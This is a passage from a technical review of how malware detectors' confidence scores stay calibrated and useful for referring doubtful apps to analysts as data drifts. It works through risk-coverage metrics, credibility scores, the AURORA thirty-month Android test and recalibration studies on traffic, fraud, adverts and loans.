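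Reliability also depends on the task. A detector can still separate malware from benign files after changes that ruin a finer classification, such as identifying the malware family. In EMBER2024, the Wacatac family changed so much that the *VX-One* network recognised only 12.9% of its samples as Wacatac and labelled 85% "unknown", yet the network's score for malicious against benign still had a ROC-AUC of 0.997 over all the test files. Very low false alarm limits make reliability harder to maintain, because a handful of unusual benign files is enough to exceed them.

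Some unfamiliar malware does make detectors uncertain. EMBER2024 includes a separate set of evasive malware, nearly all of it from unknown families. The conformal sets contained the correct label for only 27% of these files, but the median score was 0.65, or 0.93 bits of entropy, so many of the files would have gone to an analyst. About 42% of the files scored below 0.5, and the detector would have called them benign.

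Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar in the EMBER test set of 200,000 files, 363 of which belonged to families absent from training. A LightGBM ensemble and a version of MalConv with dropout were both more uncertain about most of these files than about familiar malware. A logistic regression with dropout was not, probably because the predictions of such a simple model can't vary much from one dropout pass to another. The study compared whole distributions, so it doesn't show how many of the 363 files a referral threshold would catch.

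The Windows tests also cover a short period. The newest BODMAS files appeared 21 months after the last EMBER training files. The Android detectors that Haque and colleagues tested missed half of the malware two to three years after training, and Windows detectors might decline just as far if left unchanged for that long.

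## Does confidence still separate right from wrong predictions?

When a company refers a fixed number of doubtful apps to analysts each month, or chooses apps to label, only the order of the confidence scores matters. Staying calibrated is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a detector to be useful for referral.

### Calibrated numbers in a useless order

A detector that gives every app the same score can be perfectly calibrated, but an analyst who uses its scores to choose apps would do no better than picking at random.

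With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, but with three or more, predictions can occasionally swap places. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) construct two predictions whose confidences are 0.576 and 0.512 at T = 1 but 0.411 and 0.428 at T = 3. Such swaps are rare because they require finely matched logits.

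Platt scaling can change how predictions rank by confidence even with two classes, because its constant raises confidence in one class and lowers it in the other. Take a malware prediction with a logit of 2 and a benign one with a logit of −1.8. Adding −0.75 to both gives 1.25 and −2.55, so the benign prediction becomes the more confident one.

### The risk–coverage curve

To measure the order, we can sort the predictions from most to least confident, keep more and more of them, and record the error rate among those kept, which is called the selective risk. Here are ten apps, two of them mislabelled:

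| Apps kept | Confidence of the last app kept | Its label is | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | wrong | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.95 | right | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.92 | right | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.88 | right | 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.83 | right | 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.76 | right | 0.125 |
| 9 | 0.68 | right | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.57 | wrong | 0.200 |

The risk–coverage curve plots the last column against the share of apps kept. The area under it is the average of that column, 0.153. The best possible order puts both errors last and gives an area of 0.031. The difference, 0.122, is the excess area (E-AURC), where lower is better and a perfect order gives 0.

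Failure AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one wrong and one right prediction in which the wrong prediction has lower confidence. Two wrong and eight right predictions make 16 pairs. The error ranked tenth by confidence is less confident than all eight correct predictions, and the error ranked third is less confident than two of them, so failure AUROC is 10/16 = 0.625.

If the errors were in sixth and seventh place instead, failure AUROC would still be 0.625, but the E-AURC would fall to 0.081. An error near the top of the list stays among the kept apps at almost every coverage, so it adds more to the area. With ten apps, an error in first place adds 29 times as much as one in last place. If all ten predictions have a confidence of 0.80, failure AUROC is 0.5 and the E-AURC is 0.169.

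The E-AURC also depends on the share of predictions that are wrong. Ranking predictions at random gives about 0.01 if 1% of them are wrong and nearly 0.08 if 8% are. The E-AURC is therefore best read alongside the F1 score.

### Ranking error

Rabanser and Papernot compare a detector's accuracy at each coverage c with the best possible for its overall accuracy a. If confidence ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, the detector would make no errors up to a coverage of a, and its accuracy would be a/c beyond that. The E-AURC is the gap between this ideal accuracy and the real one, averaged over all coverages.

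Part of the gap is ranking error. Let g(x) be the probability that the prediction for an app with features x is right. At coverage c,

ranking error = (average g over the fraction c of apps with the highest g) − (average g over the fraction c with the highest confidence).

In the earlier example, the apps scored 0.90 included close copies of a known trojan (group A), of which 98% were malware, and apps that send text messages for various reasons (group B), of which 50% were. Suppose the groups are equally large and the company keeps half of the predictions. Because all the scores are tied, it keeps a random mixture, and 74% of the predictions it keeps are right. If it kept only group A, the best choice, 98% would be right, so the ranking error is 0.24. Recalibration gives both groups the same new score, so the ranking error stays at 0.24. The remaining 0.02 of the gap comes from the few harmless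 copies in group A, which no ranking could separate from the malicious ones.

Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the whole gap with five terms: label noise, the limits of the model, ranking error, chance variation in the test data, and a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift. The bound is of little use for malware detectors because the second term, as they define it, is close to 1 for every benign app that a detector correctly and confidently calls benign. Their definition of ranking error does not have this problem.

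In experiments on CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of three networks but left their E-AURC almost unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced E-AURC the most. The gap widened as the researchers corrupted the test images more strongly.

One can test for ranking error by training a second model to predict the detector's mistakes from the apps' features and the detector's score. If the second model predicts them better than the detector's confidence does, confidence is not the best available ranking. For malware, this test requires labelled examples of recent mistakes, and those labels arrive late.

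### Rejection by comparison with older apps

Several malware detectors replace ordinary confidence with a score designed to recognise drift. Transcendent, the method of Barbero and colleagues, compares a new app with labelled calibration apps of the class that the detector predicts:

p = (1 + number of those calibration apps at least as unusual as the new one) / (1 + number of those calibration apps).

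This p-value for the predicted class is the app's credibility, and Transcendent rejects apps with low credibility. The detector's raw score can serve as the measure of how unusual an app is, since a high logit is unusual for a benign app and a low one is unusual for malware. Suppose a detector calls an app with a logit of −1 benign, and 19 of 999 benign calibration apps have a logit of −1 or higher. Counting the app itself, its credibility is 20/1,000 = 0.02, so a company that refers every app with credibility below 0.05 would refer it.

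If the calibration apps and the new app are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, then at most 5% of benign apps get a p-value of 0.05 or less. This guarantee holds because a new benign app is equally likely to rank anywhere among the benign calibration apps.

Drift breaks this assumption, since the calibration apps are all older and may differ systematically from the new one. If benign apps have changed, far more than 5% of them can look unusual, and Barbero and colleagues saw rejection rates rise above their target. Drift can also cause the company to keep wrong predictions when new malware resembles benign apps. If 299 of the 999 benign calibration apps have a logit at least as high as a new malicious app's, that app's credibility is 0.30, and the company keeps the wrong prediction. Even without drift, the guarantee covers how often benign apps look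 unusual, not how often benign predictions are right.

CADE and HCC measure distances inside a neural network instead. HCC is the detector of Chen, Ding and Wagner that uses the pseudo loss.

- CADE finds the centre of each training group (benign apps, and each malware family) and the usual distance of the group's members from it. An app's score is the smallest number of typical deviations, over all groups, by which its distance differs from the usual one. If a group's members are usually 2.0 from the centre with a typical deviation of 0.5, an app at 4.0 scores 4 for that group.
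- The pseudo loss in the version tested by Herzog and colleagues looks at an app's 1,023 nearest labelled neighbours. It grows if neighbours with the predicted label are far away, if neighbours with the other label are close, or if the ordinary confidence is low.

The detector in *DRMD* can learn when to reject an app through reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and receives rewards. For each app, the network chooses "benign", "malware" or "reject". Rejecting an app it would have mislabelled earns a tenth of the penalty it avoids, while rejecting one it would have labelled correctly brings a penalty of ten times the reward it gives up. Without a reward for rejection, the network never rejected anything.

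With this learned action, the detector beat the best of three other detectors in 11 of 12 settings when all of them rejected the same number of apps. Its average advantage was 18.7 points of AUT (the F1 score averaged over time). Most of that advantage came from a small set of 379 features on which the other detectors did badly. With Drebin's features, the difference ranged from −2.3 to +8.3 points.

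### A test over thirty months

Herzog and colleagues compared these methods in AURORA, their framework for testing confidence over time. They used an extended version of Hypercube with 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. The detectors trained on the 67,953 apps from 2021. Each month from January 2022, a detector labelled the new apps, received the true labels of the 400 it rated most uncertain, and updated itself. The researchers used the first six months only to set the referral threshold and tested on the remaining 30, from July 2022 to December 2024.

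The ten detectors were Drebin, DeepDrebin, CADE, HCC, DRMD (with its reject action switched off), a random forest, SecSVM, RAMDA, TIF and MalCertain. SecSVM is a version of Drebin that limits the size of every weight. RAMDA adds a network that learns to reconstruct an app's features, and it labels apps that the network reconstructs badly as malware. TIF is designed to learn features that stay informative from month to month. MalCertain uses several uncertainty estimates to change some benign predictions to malware.

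Herzog and colleagues also applied Transcendent's credibility score to Drebin and DeepDrebin, using either one set of calibration apps or five sets in rotation. They tested CADE and HCC with both ordinary confidence and their own scores, which makes 16 cases. The table gives averages over five runs, with the E-AURC multiplied by 100.

| Detector and score | F1 | E-AURC | Errors among the 400 most uncertain apps | Change in F1 from referral (points) | Failure AUROC, first → last six months |
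|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 | 0.72 → 0.65 |
| Drebin | 30.4% | 5.18 | 29.7% | −7.3 | 0.67 → 0.65 |
| Random forest | 37.8% | 4.99 | 29.6% | −13.0 | 0.72 → 0.64 |
| SecSVM | 26.8% | 5.61 | 27.4% | −4.3 | 0.64 → 0.62 |
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | +0.1 | 0.74 → 0.62 |
| RAMDA | 41.5% | 6.15 | 30.1% | −7.3 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| TIF | 38.3% | 5.68 | 27.5% | −18.1 | 0.62 → 0.63 |
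| MalCertain | 29.7% | 6.35 | 28.4% | −5.0 | 0.67 → 0.64 |
| CADE, confidence | 38.3% | 7.04 | 21.4% | −35.5 | 0.54 → 0.59 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| HCC, confidence | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 | 0.64 → 0.65 |
| HCC, pseudo loss | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 | 0.62 → 0.48 |
| Drebin, credibility, one set | 31.5% | 5.24 | 27.2% | +6.0 | 0.66 → 0.63 |
| Drebin, credibility, five sets | 32.2% | 5.17 | 27.2% | +6.1 | 0.66 → 0.63 |
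| DeepDrebin, credibility, one set | 37.7% | 4.87 | 25.3% | +6.4 | 0.71 → 0.59 |
| DeepDrebin, credibility, five sets | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 | 0.71 → 0.61 |

The decline in F1 scores mentioned earlier appeared in all 16 cases and in each of the five runs, despite 400 new labels every month. DRMD had the highest F1 score, 43.5%, but DeepDrebin's confidence scores best separated its right predictions from its wrong ones. When Herzog and colleagues repeated the test with 50, 100 and 200 labels a month, DRMD always had the highest F1 score, and DeepDrebin, with or without credibility, always had the lowest E-AURC.

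In a typical case, 8.1% of all predictions were wrong. Among the half of its predictions that DeepDrebin was most confident about, 4.6% were wrong, whereas a perfect ranking would have left no errors in that half. DRMD's error rate was highest among its most confident predictions, reaching 13.0% in the top 1%. For CADE's distance score, the error rate in the top 1% was 16.8%. A company using that score would have had to keep the top 35% or so of apps before the error rate fell to that of apps chosen at random.

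The error rate among the 400 most uncertain apps ranged from 17.2% to 30.6%, compared with 11.7% among apps chosen at random.

### Why referral can lower the F1 score

In nine of the 16 cases, the F1 score was lower on the kept apps than on all apps, even though referral removes some wrong predictions. This is because the F1 score doesn't count correctly labelled benign apps. It depends only on how much malware the detector catches, how much it misses and how many false alarms it raises. If many of the malicious apps it catches have scores near 0.5, referral removes those correct predictions too, which can lower the F1 score.

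Suppose 3,400 apps arrive in a month, 340 of them malicious. A detector catches 87, misses 253 and raises 24 false alarms, which gives an F1 score of 39% and an error rate of 8.1%, close to DeepDrebin's average F1 score and the typical error rate above. The company refers 400 apps. The table compares two ways of choosing them, with invented but plausible numbers:

| Apps referred | Malware caught | Malware missed | False alarms | F1 on kept apps |
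|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 253 | 24 | 39% |
| The 400 closest to a score of 0.5 | 44 | 185 | 8 | 31% |
| 400 apps labelled benign | 87 | 179 | 24 | 46% |

Choosing the apps closest to 0.5 removes more errors (84 versus 74), but it also removes half of the malware the detector had caught.

Credibility probably works like the last row, which would explain its gain of 6 to 7 points. A detector that misses a lot of malware gives many malicious calibration apps low logits. An app barely labelled malware, with a logit of 0.5, is therefore not unusual for malware, so its credibility is high and the company keeps the label. Few benign calibration apps have a logit near 0, so an app with a logit of −0.5 has low credibility as a benign app and goes to the analysts. As a result, most referrals are apps labelled benign, and the company keeps its malware detections.

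A higher F1 score on the kept apps doesn't mean that the company catches more malware in the end, as Herzog and colleagues also point out. If the analysts correct every referred app in the example, 193 errors remain (a final F1 score of 62%) when the company refers the apps closest to 0.5, and 203 remain (61%) when it refers only apps labelled benign. The choice of which apps to refer mostly affects whether the analysts spend their time confirming detections or looking for missed malware.

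The two HCC cases make identical predictions and differ only in the score. The F1 score on the kept apps was 43.2% with the pseudo loss and 25.8% with ordinary confidence, even though the pseudo loss ranked errors less well. The pseudo loss also referred more apps, 16.2% against 10.2%. CADE with ordinary confidence was the extreme case, referring nearly a quarter of all apps and reaching an F1 score of only 2.7% on the rest. Herzog and colleagues excluded about a fifth of its months because fewer than 20 apps were left.

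The *DRMD* study had reported much larger benefits from referral. With 400 labels and 400 referrals a month on an earlier version of Hypercube, the AUT rose from 77.4% to 86.0%, while Herzog and colleagues found almost no change for the same detector. The *DRMD* study rejected exactly the 400 most uncertain apps each month, whereas Herzog and colleagues used a threshold set in advance. This difference in method is unlikely to explain the gap, because when Herzog and colleagues tested choosing the 400 apps afterwards, the F1 score on kept apps fell by a further 1.8 points on average. Differences in the data probably matter more. The *DRMD* test ended in 2023 and required four antivirus alarms, instead of two, to call an app malware. Herzog and colleagues' test continued through 2024, and 48 of their 80 runs had their worst month in October or November of that year.

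### The order gets worse too

A detector can make more mistakes over time and still give them lower confidence than its correct predictions. Herzog and colleagues calculated the failure AUROC for every month and fitted a trend, which was downward in 13 of the 16 cases. DeepDrebin's AUROC fell from 0.72 over the first six test months to 0.65 over the last six. For HCC's pseudo loss, it fell from 0.62 to 0.48, so by the end a wrong prediction scored as more certain than a correct one slightly more than half the time. The AUROC for HCC's ordinary confidence stayed at about 0.65, so a drift score can degrade faster than the confidence it was meant to improve on.

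Credibility did not slow the decline in F1. The four Transcendent variants lost 1.23 to 1.34 points a month, while Drebin and DeepDrebin without credibility lost 1.32 and 1.23. The variants' failure AUROC fell faster. With five calibration sets, DeepDrebin's went from 0.71 to 0.61.

Two features of the method may explain this. Credibility uses the same raw score as ordinary confidence, so a missed malicious app looks credible if its logit is typical of benign apps. The calibration apps also become outdated because they come from the pool of all labelled apps. By December 2024, that pool held 67,953 apps from 2021 and only about 14,000 newer ones, which the method had selected for labelling because their credibility was lowest. New apps were therefore far from exchangeable with the apps they were compared with.

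Herzog and colleagues also tried a referral threshold that stayed fixed after June 2022. DeepDrebin then referred only 104 apps a month against a target of 400. A decline in the number of apps arriving each month explains only part of the shortfall, since referring a constant share of them would still have meant about 300 a month. The detector, which kept retraining, had become more certain about new apps while its F1 score fell. A company that tracked only the number of uncertain apps would have thought the detector was improving.

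### Older collections show less decline

The steady fall in F1 scores did not appear everywhere. Herzog and colleagues ran five of the methods on three older collections. With 400 labels a month, DeepDrebin's results were:

| Collection | Test months | F1 | Errors among the 400 most uncertain apps (random choice) | Change in F1 from referral (points) | Failure AUROC, first → last six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
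| APIGraph, up to 2018 | 65 | 92.8% | 70.6% (11.8%) | +3.3 | 0.86 → 0.90 |
| Transcendent, up to 2018 | 35 | 89.9% | 60.5% (15.4%) | +4.5 | 0.88 → 0.72 |
| AndroZoo, 2020–2021 | 17 | 69.7% | 64.0% (37.0%) | +11.0 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| Hypercube, 2022–2024 | 30 | 38.5% | 30.3% (11.7%) | −7.4 | 0.72 → 0.65 |

On APIGraph, F1 scores changed by at most 0.12 points a month, whichever method and number of labels Herzog and colleagues used. On Transcendent, the changes ranged from −0.55 to +0.14, and on AndroZoo most scores rose. Referral also raised DeepDrebin's F1 score on the kept apps in all three collections, as intended.

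A detector's F1 score can hold steady or rise while its confidence gets worse at separating right from wrong predictions. On Transcendent, DeepDrebin's F1 score showed no trend while its failure AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.72. On AndroZoo with only 50 labels a month, its F1 score rose by 1.8 points a month, but its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

These comparisons don't prove that apps have been changing faster in recent years. APIGraph's threshold of 15 antivirus alarms leaves out many hard cases. Herzog and colleagues also retrained DeepDrebin from scratch every month on the older collections, but on Hypercube they kept its weights and updated it on the latest 5,000 labelled apps.

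In the main comparison, Herzog and colleagues assume that analysts return 400 correct labels at once, although Massidda and colleagues found that referred apps are hard to judge even after running them in a sandbox. Every detector used Drebin's features, so the results may not carry over to other inputs or to Windows. The test had no control group in which the apps to label were chosen at random, so it doesn't show whether labelling the most uncertain apps is a good way to keep a detector up to date. When Herzog and colleagues reran the same configurations, the results for HCC, TIF and MalCertain matched exactly, but those for DRMD, DeepDrebin and four others did not, because nobody had kept the original version of the training code. Earlier versions of the study contain different numbers because Herzog and colleagues later added detectors and recalculated every result that depends on a referral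 threshold.

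## Can a detector be recalibrated as the data changes?

A company can keep its detector and change only how its scores map to probabilities. Some methods for this need no new labels, but they rely on assumptions that often fail for new malware. Others need new labels, which arrive late and in small numbers.

### Weighting old programs by how common they are now

A company always has labelled programs from the past and unlabelled programs from the present. If the change between them is a covariate shift, these are enough in principle to recalibrate the detector. Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss that the company minimises when it fits a calibrator, for example the negative log-likelihood of the rescaled score. Its average over the new programs is

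E_new[ℓ] = Σ P_new(x) P(y | x) ℓ(x, y)

= Σ P_old(x) × [P_new(x) / P_old(x)] × P(y | x) ℓ(x, y)

= E_old[w(x) ℓ(x, y)], with w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x).

The second line multiplies and divides by P_old(x). The third rewrites the sum as an average over old programs, which is correct only if P(y | x) has not changed. So the company can fit its calibrator on old labels if it weights each old program by how common its features are now relative to before. Pampari and Ermon proposed this method, called importance weighting, for calibration.

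In the earlier example, a detector scored every app in groups A and B 0.90, and the mix changed from 5 : 1 to 1 : 1. Suppose the company has 600 labelled apps from the old mix:

| Group | Old apps | Malware among them | Weight | Weighted apps | Weighted malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 490 | 0.6 | 300 | 294 |
| B | 100 | 50 | 3 | 300 | 150 |
| Both | 600 | 540 | | 600 | 444 |

The weighted share of malware is 444/600 = 74%, the true share in the new mix. A temperature of 2.1 would lower the score from 0.90 to 0.74 to match, but both groups would still get the same score.

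The weights are unknown, but a second classifier can estimate them. The company trains it on equal numbers of old and new programs to predict which are old. If g(x) is the predicted probability that program x is old, its weight is (1 − g(x)) / g(x). In the example, g is 0.625 for A and 0.25 for B, which gives weights of 0.6 and 3.

Pampari and Ermon first tested the method with exact weights. They trained a network to tell apart two kinds of photo in a ratio of 1:4, then tested it on photos in a ratio of 4:1, so the weights were 4 and 0.25. Ordinary temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.124. Adding the weights lowered it to 0.030, almost as good as the 0.027 reached by fitting the temperature on labelled photos from the new mix.

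Estimated weights worked less reliably. Across 20 shifts from one image collection to another, weighting lowered the ECE of Platt scaling in 18 and that of temperature scaling in only 11. Pampari and Ermon also found that weighting can do harm when the calibration set is small, and that noisy weights can leave a classifier worse calibrated than before any correction.

There is little evidence on malware. In *VX-One*, Juan Santillana applied weights of this kind to conformal prediction on Windows files from twelve later weeks. The weights changed weekly coverage by at most 2.2 percentage points, in no consistent direction. Coverage was already close to its target, so there was little to correct.

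### When the old programs do not cover the new ones

Importance weighting requires that every kind of new program also occurs among the old ones. If P_old(x) is zero, the weight is undefined and there is no old program to apply it to. Suppose 3% of the old apps with a score of 0.03 were malware. In the new month, 10% of the apps with that score belong to a new malware family whose features never occurred before, and the rest are the same mix of apps as before. The old apps with that score all get the same weight, so the weighted estimate stays at 3%, while the true share of malware is 0.9 × 3% + 10% = 12.7%.

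Guarantees weaken well before the weights become infinite. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, assume that no weight exceeds some number U and prove an upper limit on the calibration error for new data. One part of the limit is the classifier's weighted error on old data. Another is (1 + U)⁴ times the excess error of the classifier that separates old data from new. If that excess error is 0.001, this part is 0.26 for U = 3 and 14.6 for U = 10. The calibration error can never be nearly that large, so the theorem guarantees nothing when U = 10.

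Gupta and colleagues give a guarantee for methods that sort scores into bins and extend it to covariate shift. Without shift, they calculate a confidence interval for the share of malware in each bin and use its midpoint as the new score. The error is then at most half the interval's width, except with a small probability chosen in advance. Weighting widens such intervals because a few old programs have large weights. In the table above, it increases the uncertainty about the share of malware from about ±2 to about ±5 percentage points, because the result depends mostly on the 100 apps in group B.

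Pampari and Ermon, like Park and colleagues, try to improve coverage by comparing old and new data through features in which the two look alike. Park and colleagues train a network to produce such features. Using them keeps the weights small, but it could hide a new malware family, because a family that looks like benign apps in those features gets the malware rate of benign apps.

Drebin's features have the same problem. If they include strings that are new this year, many new apps have no counterpart in the old data. Leaving those strings out gives more of the new apps counterparts, but malware and benign apps that differ only in those strings then have identical features, which can break the covariate shift assumption.

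The classifier that estimates the weights is still useful for flagging apps. If it gives an app a probability near 1 of being new, the old data is a poor guide to that app, and the company can refer the app to an analyst whatever its malware score. This would miss new malware whose features are all familiar.

### When one temperature is enough

Temperature scaling works under a shift only if the same factor corrects every logit. Abderaouf Bahi derives this condition for a simple graph network in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*. Suppose malware and benign apps are equally common, and their logits follow normal distributions with means m and −m and the same variance s². By Bayes' rule, the true log odds of malware at logit t are

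2mt / s² = κt, with κ = 2m / s².

The detector outputs σ(t), but the true probability is σ(κt). The detector is calibrated if κ = 1, as it is when m = 2 and s² = 4. Otherwise, dividing the logit by a temperature of 1/κ corrects it. If the new apps are noisier and s² doubles to 8, κ falls to 0.5 and the correct temperature is 2. An app with a logit of 4 then gets a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.98. The correct temperature is also 2 if m falls to 1 and s² stays at 4.

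In Bahi's model, an item's logit depends on the average features of the items it links to. If fewer of the links lead to items of the same class, m shrinks and the network becomes overconfident. When only half the links do, κ is zero and the size of a logit gives no information about whether the prediction is correct. Below half, κ is negative, so more confident predictions are more likely to be wrong, and no positive temperature can fix that. In simulations, the temperatures from the formula closely matched the best ones (correlation 0.99).

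Malware detectors can break the condition. If malware makes up 10% of apps instead of half, the log odds contain an extra constant, ln(0.1 / 0.9) = −2.2, so one temperature cannot generally correct for label shift, as Santillana proves. If the logits of malware vary more than those of benign apps, the log odds also contain a term in t², and even Platt scaling is not exact.

New families are a bigger problem because they affect only some of the apps. Suppose a detector is 98.2% confident in each of 1,000 verdicts, so all its logits are 4 or −4. It classifies 98.2% of the 900 familiar apps correctly, but it calls all 100 apps from a new malware family benign. Its overall accuracy is 88%, so the best temperature is about 2. That lowers its confidence to 88% for every app and makes the ECE on confidence zero. But the detector is now underconfident on the familiar apps and still wrong about every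 app in the new family.

Even when a single temperature would be enough, finding it requires knowing how accurate the detector now is. Bahi tried to estimate this without labels, from the share of confident predictions and from how often predictions changed when the inputs changed slightly. He then chose the temperature that made average confidence equal to the lower of the two estimates. In a simulation with noisier features, this lowered the ECE from 0.203 to 0.100. But on each of five real graphs with added noise, it gave a higher ECE than no calibration. The largest rise was from 0.085 to 0.432, because the method estimated an accuracy of 81% when the actual accuracy was 38%. A temperature fitted on new labels brought the ECE to 0.024 or less on all five.

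### Recalibrating with labels from the previous period

Santillana tested recalibration on network traffic, using labels that arrived late. The data came from CIC-IDS2017, which was recorded over five days and describes each connection with 77 statistics. A small neural network was trained on the earlier days to recognise attacks, and then scored Friday's traffic.

All the supervised models that Santillana compared, including tree models, had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.39 and 0.45 on the later traffic in CIC-IDS2017. When Santillana split that dataset's connections at random, the ECE was at most 0.001. Santillana describes the ECE as rising from 0.04 to 0.40, but the 0.04 seems to come from a different traffic collection.

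For the recalibration test, Santillana divided the Friday traffic into two periods. The first had 138,000 connections and included a flood attack meant to overwhelm a server. The second had 286,000 and included port scans, which probe a computer for ways in and were absent from the training data. Santillana calls the periods day 1 and day 2 and treats the labels as arriving one day late, though both periods come from the same Friday.

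| | Flood attack | Port scans |
|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Calibration error without correction | 0.127 | 0.553 |
| After isotonic regression on earlier validation data | 0.087 | 0.549 |
| After Platt scaling on the previous period's labels | not applicable | 0.526 |

During the flood attack, the network still ranked connections almost perfectly, so a correction learned from earlier data removed about a third of the error. During the port scans, it ranked them little better than chance, and fresh labels from the flood attack barely helped.

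Santillana notes in the appendix that the errors in the table compare the share of connections that the network labels as attacks, rather than its average score, with the share that are attacks. Attacks made up 55.5% of the port-scan period, so a network that labels every connection as an attack gets an error of 0.445, whatever its scores. A two-number correction fitted on that period's own labels got exactly 0.445 only because it put every score above 0.5. That error had looked like the limit of what recalibration could achieve.

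With the usual ECE, giving every connection a score of 0.555 would count as perfect calibration. The Brier score, which this mistake doesn't affect, fell from 0.539 to 0.504 after Platt scaling, still far worse than the 0.25 a detector would get by scoring everything 0.5. The main limit is how the network ranks connections, since even the best correction that preserves the order of the scores would leave 26% of the verdicts wrong.

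Santillana also used unlabelled traffic to estimate the new share of attacks, which the odds correction for label shift requires. The estimates were at most 4%, against a true share of 55.5%, because the network's outputs for port scans resembled those for ordinary traffic. Correcting the scores with these estimates changed the calibration error by at most 0.01.

Retraining improved the ranking but not the calibration. Santillana continued training the network on the old data plus the labelled connections from the flood attack. One pass through the data raised the ROC-AUC on the port scans from 0.56 to 0.80 and two passes raised it to 0.84, but four lowered it to 0.76. The calibration error barely changed, from 0.553 to 0.554. Platt scaling on the flood-attack labels could not correct the calibration, because it added a constant between −0.3 and −0.7 to the logits when the port scans needed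 one between 8 and 13.

A network can also learn to be unsure about a new attack, but it apparently needs to see real, labelled examples of it. On the other traffic collection, Santillana left out one type of attack at a time, then added labelled examples of it and trained the network to be undecided between the known types on them. The share of that attack on which the network was less than 50% confident in any known type rose from 38% to 88%. With artificial examples, made by adding noise to familiar connections, the share was 35%.

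### Evidence from fraud, adverts and loans

Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, trained several networks to find fraud among Bitcoin transactions from 34 periods of about two weeks, then tested them on the next 15. The fitted temperatures were between 0.92 and 1.04, so temperature scaling had almost no effect. For one network, it lowered the ECE only from 0.284 to 0.282. One would expect this if the calibration transactions resembled the training data.

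The fraud itself must have changed, because the share of it that this network caught fell from 54% in the first eight test periods to 9% in the last seven. Label shift alone would leave that share unchanged. Maganti attributes the networks' decline to a fall in fraud from 11.6% of transactions in training to as little as 0.3% in one test period. But in the final period, fraud was back at 11.8% of transactions and the network caught only 4% of it.

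Part of the calibration error may have been there from the start. During training, Maganti weighted each fraudulent transaction roughly three to four times as heavily as a legitimate one. Santillana points out that such weights add a constant to the logits, here between 1.0 and 1.5, which temperature scaling cannot remove.

The advert-click models that Liu tested were much better calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.01. Over four successive days, the ECE of a logistic regression rose from 0.0091 to 0.0116, then fell to 0.0082 and 0.0057. The average prediction was too low on some days and too high on others.

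For each test day, Liu refitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the previous six hours of data. Recalibration reduced the ECE by up to 61%, but raised it in 14 to 17 of 48 cases, depending on the random starting point. In the worst case, the ECE of the logistic regression rose from 0.0054 to 0.0112. Its predictions had been too low during the six hours, so the correction raised them, but the next day they were already too high. Each fit used at least 600,000 adverts, so a shortage of data does not explain this.

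The number of hours of data mattered more. On the same test days, recalibration did harm in 13 to 17 of 36 cases with six hours of data, in 3 to 5 with twelve hours and in 9 to 11 with 24. When Liu cut the twelve-hour sample to the size of a one-hour sample, about 93,000 adverts, the smaller sample kept 88% of the advantage over the one-hour sample. Spreading the labels over time helped more than collecting more of them. Recalibrating only when the recent ECE was high was no better than always recalibrating. The best number of hours may differ in other data.

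Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans to compare recalibration with retraining. They trained a tree model on loans from before 2010 and predicted defaults for each year from 2010 to 2018. Volatility in the table is the sum of the average yearly changes in ROC-AUC and ECE. The cost counts 5 for each retraining and 1 for each recalibration, weights the researchers assumed.

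| Policy | Mean ROC-AUC | Mean ECE | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Isotonic recalibration every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retraining every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| One retraining and two recalibrations, triggered by drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration reduced ECE by about a quarter but made it vary more from year to year. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that a flexible correction fitted on one year's loans also fits that year's peculiarities. Retraining gave about the same ECE and also improved the ranking.

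The last policy may be less effective than it appears, because the researchers chose its thresholds with knowledge of the same nine years on which they tested it. A variant with one fewer recalibration had a lower mean ECE, 0.026, but they were choosing for stability and it was less stable. The uncertainty ranges for volatility also overlap widely. Yearly recalibration assumes that a lender knows within a year which loans will fail, though many loans run for longer.

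### Calibrating on the labels that analysts produce

Malware labels also arrive late, and errors in early labels are not random. Suppose 90% of the apps that a detector scores at 0.90 are malware, but antivirus engines have so far recognised only 80% of the malicious ones. Then 72% of the apps would be labelled as malware, and a company that recalibrated on these labels would lower a correct score of 0.90 to 0.72. The same error is more dangerous at low scores. Antivirus engines may also take a while to recognise a new family that the detector misses, so early labels could make the detector's confident mistakes look correct.

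Analysts can supply better labels, but not many of them. If a company labels 400 random apps in a month, perhaps 20 of them will have a score of 0.99 or higher. Even if 10% of all apps with such scores were harmless, there would be a 12% chance that none of the 20 were. The company should therefore label a larger share of the apps in the score ranges where it blocks automatically.

Labels that analysts produce for retraining are a poor calibration set, because the analysts have usually labelled the apps the detector was least sure about. Suppose 3,400 apps arrive in a month:

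| Score | Apps | Malware among them | Labelled by analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3,000 | 7% | none |
| 0.40 | 200 | 30% | all |
| 0.60 | 200 | 50% | all |

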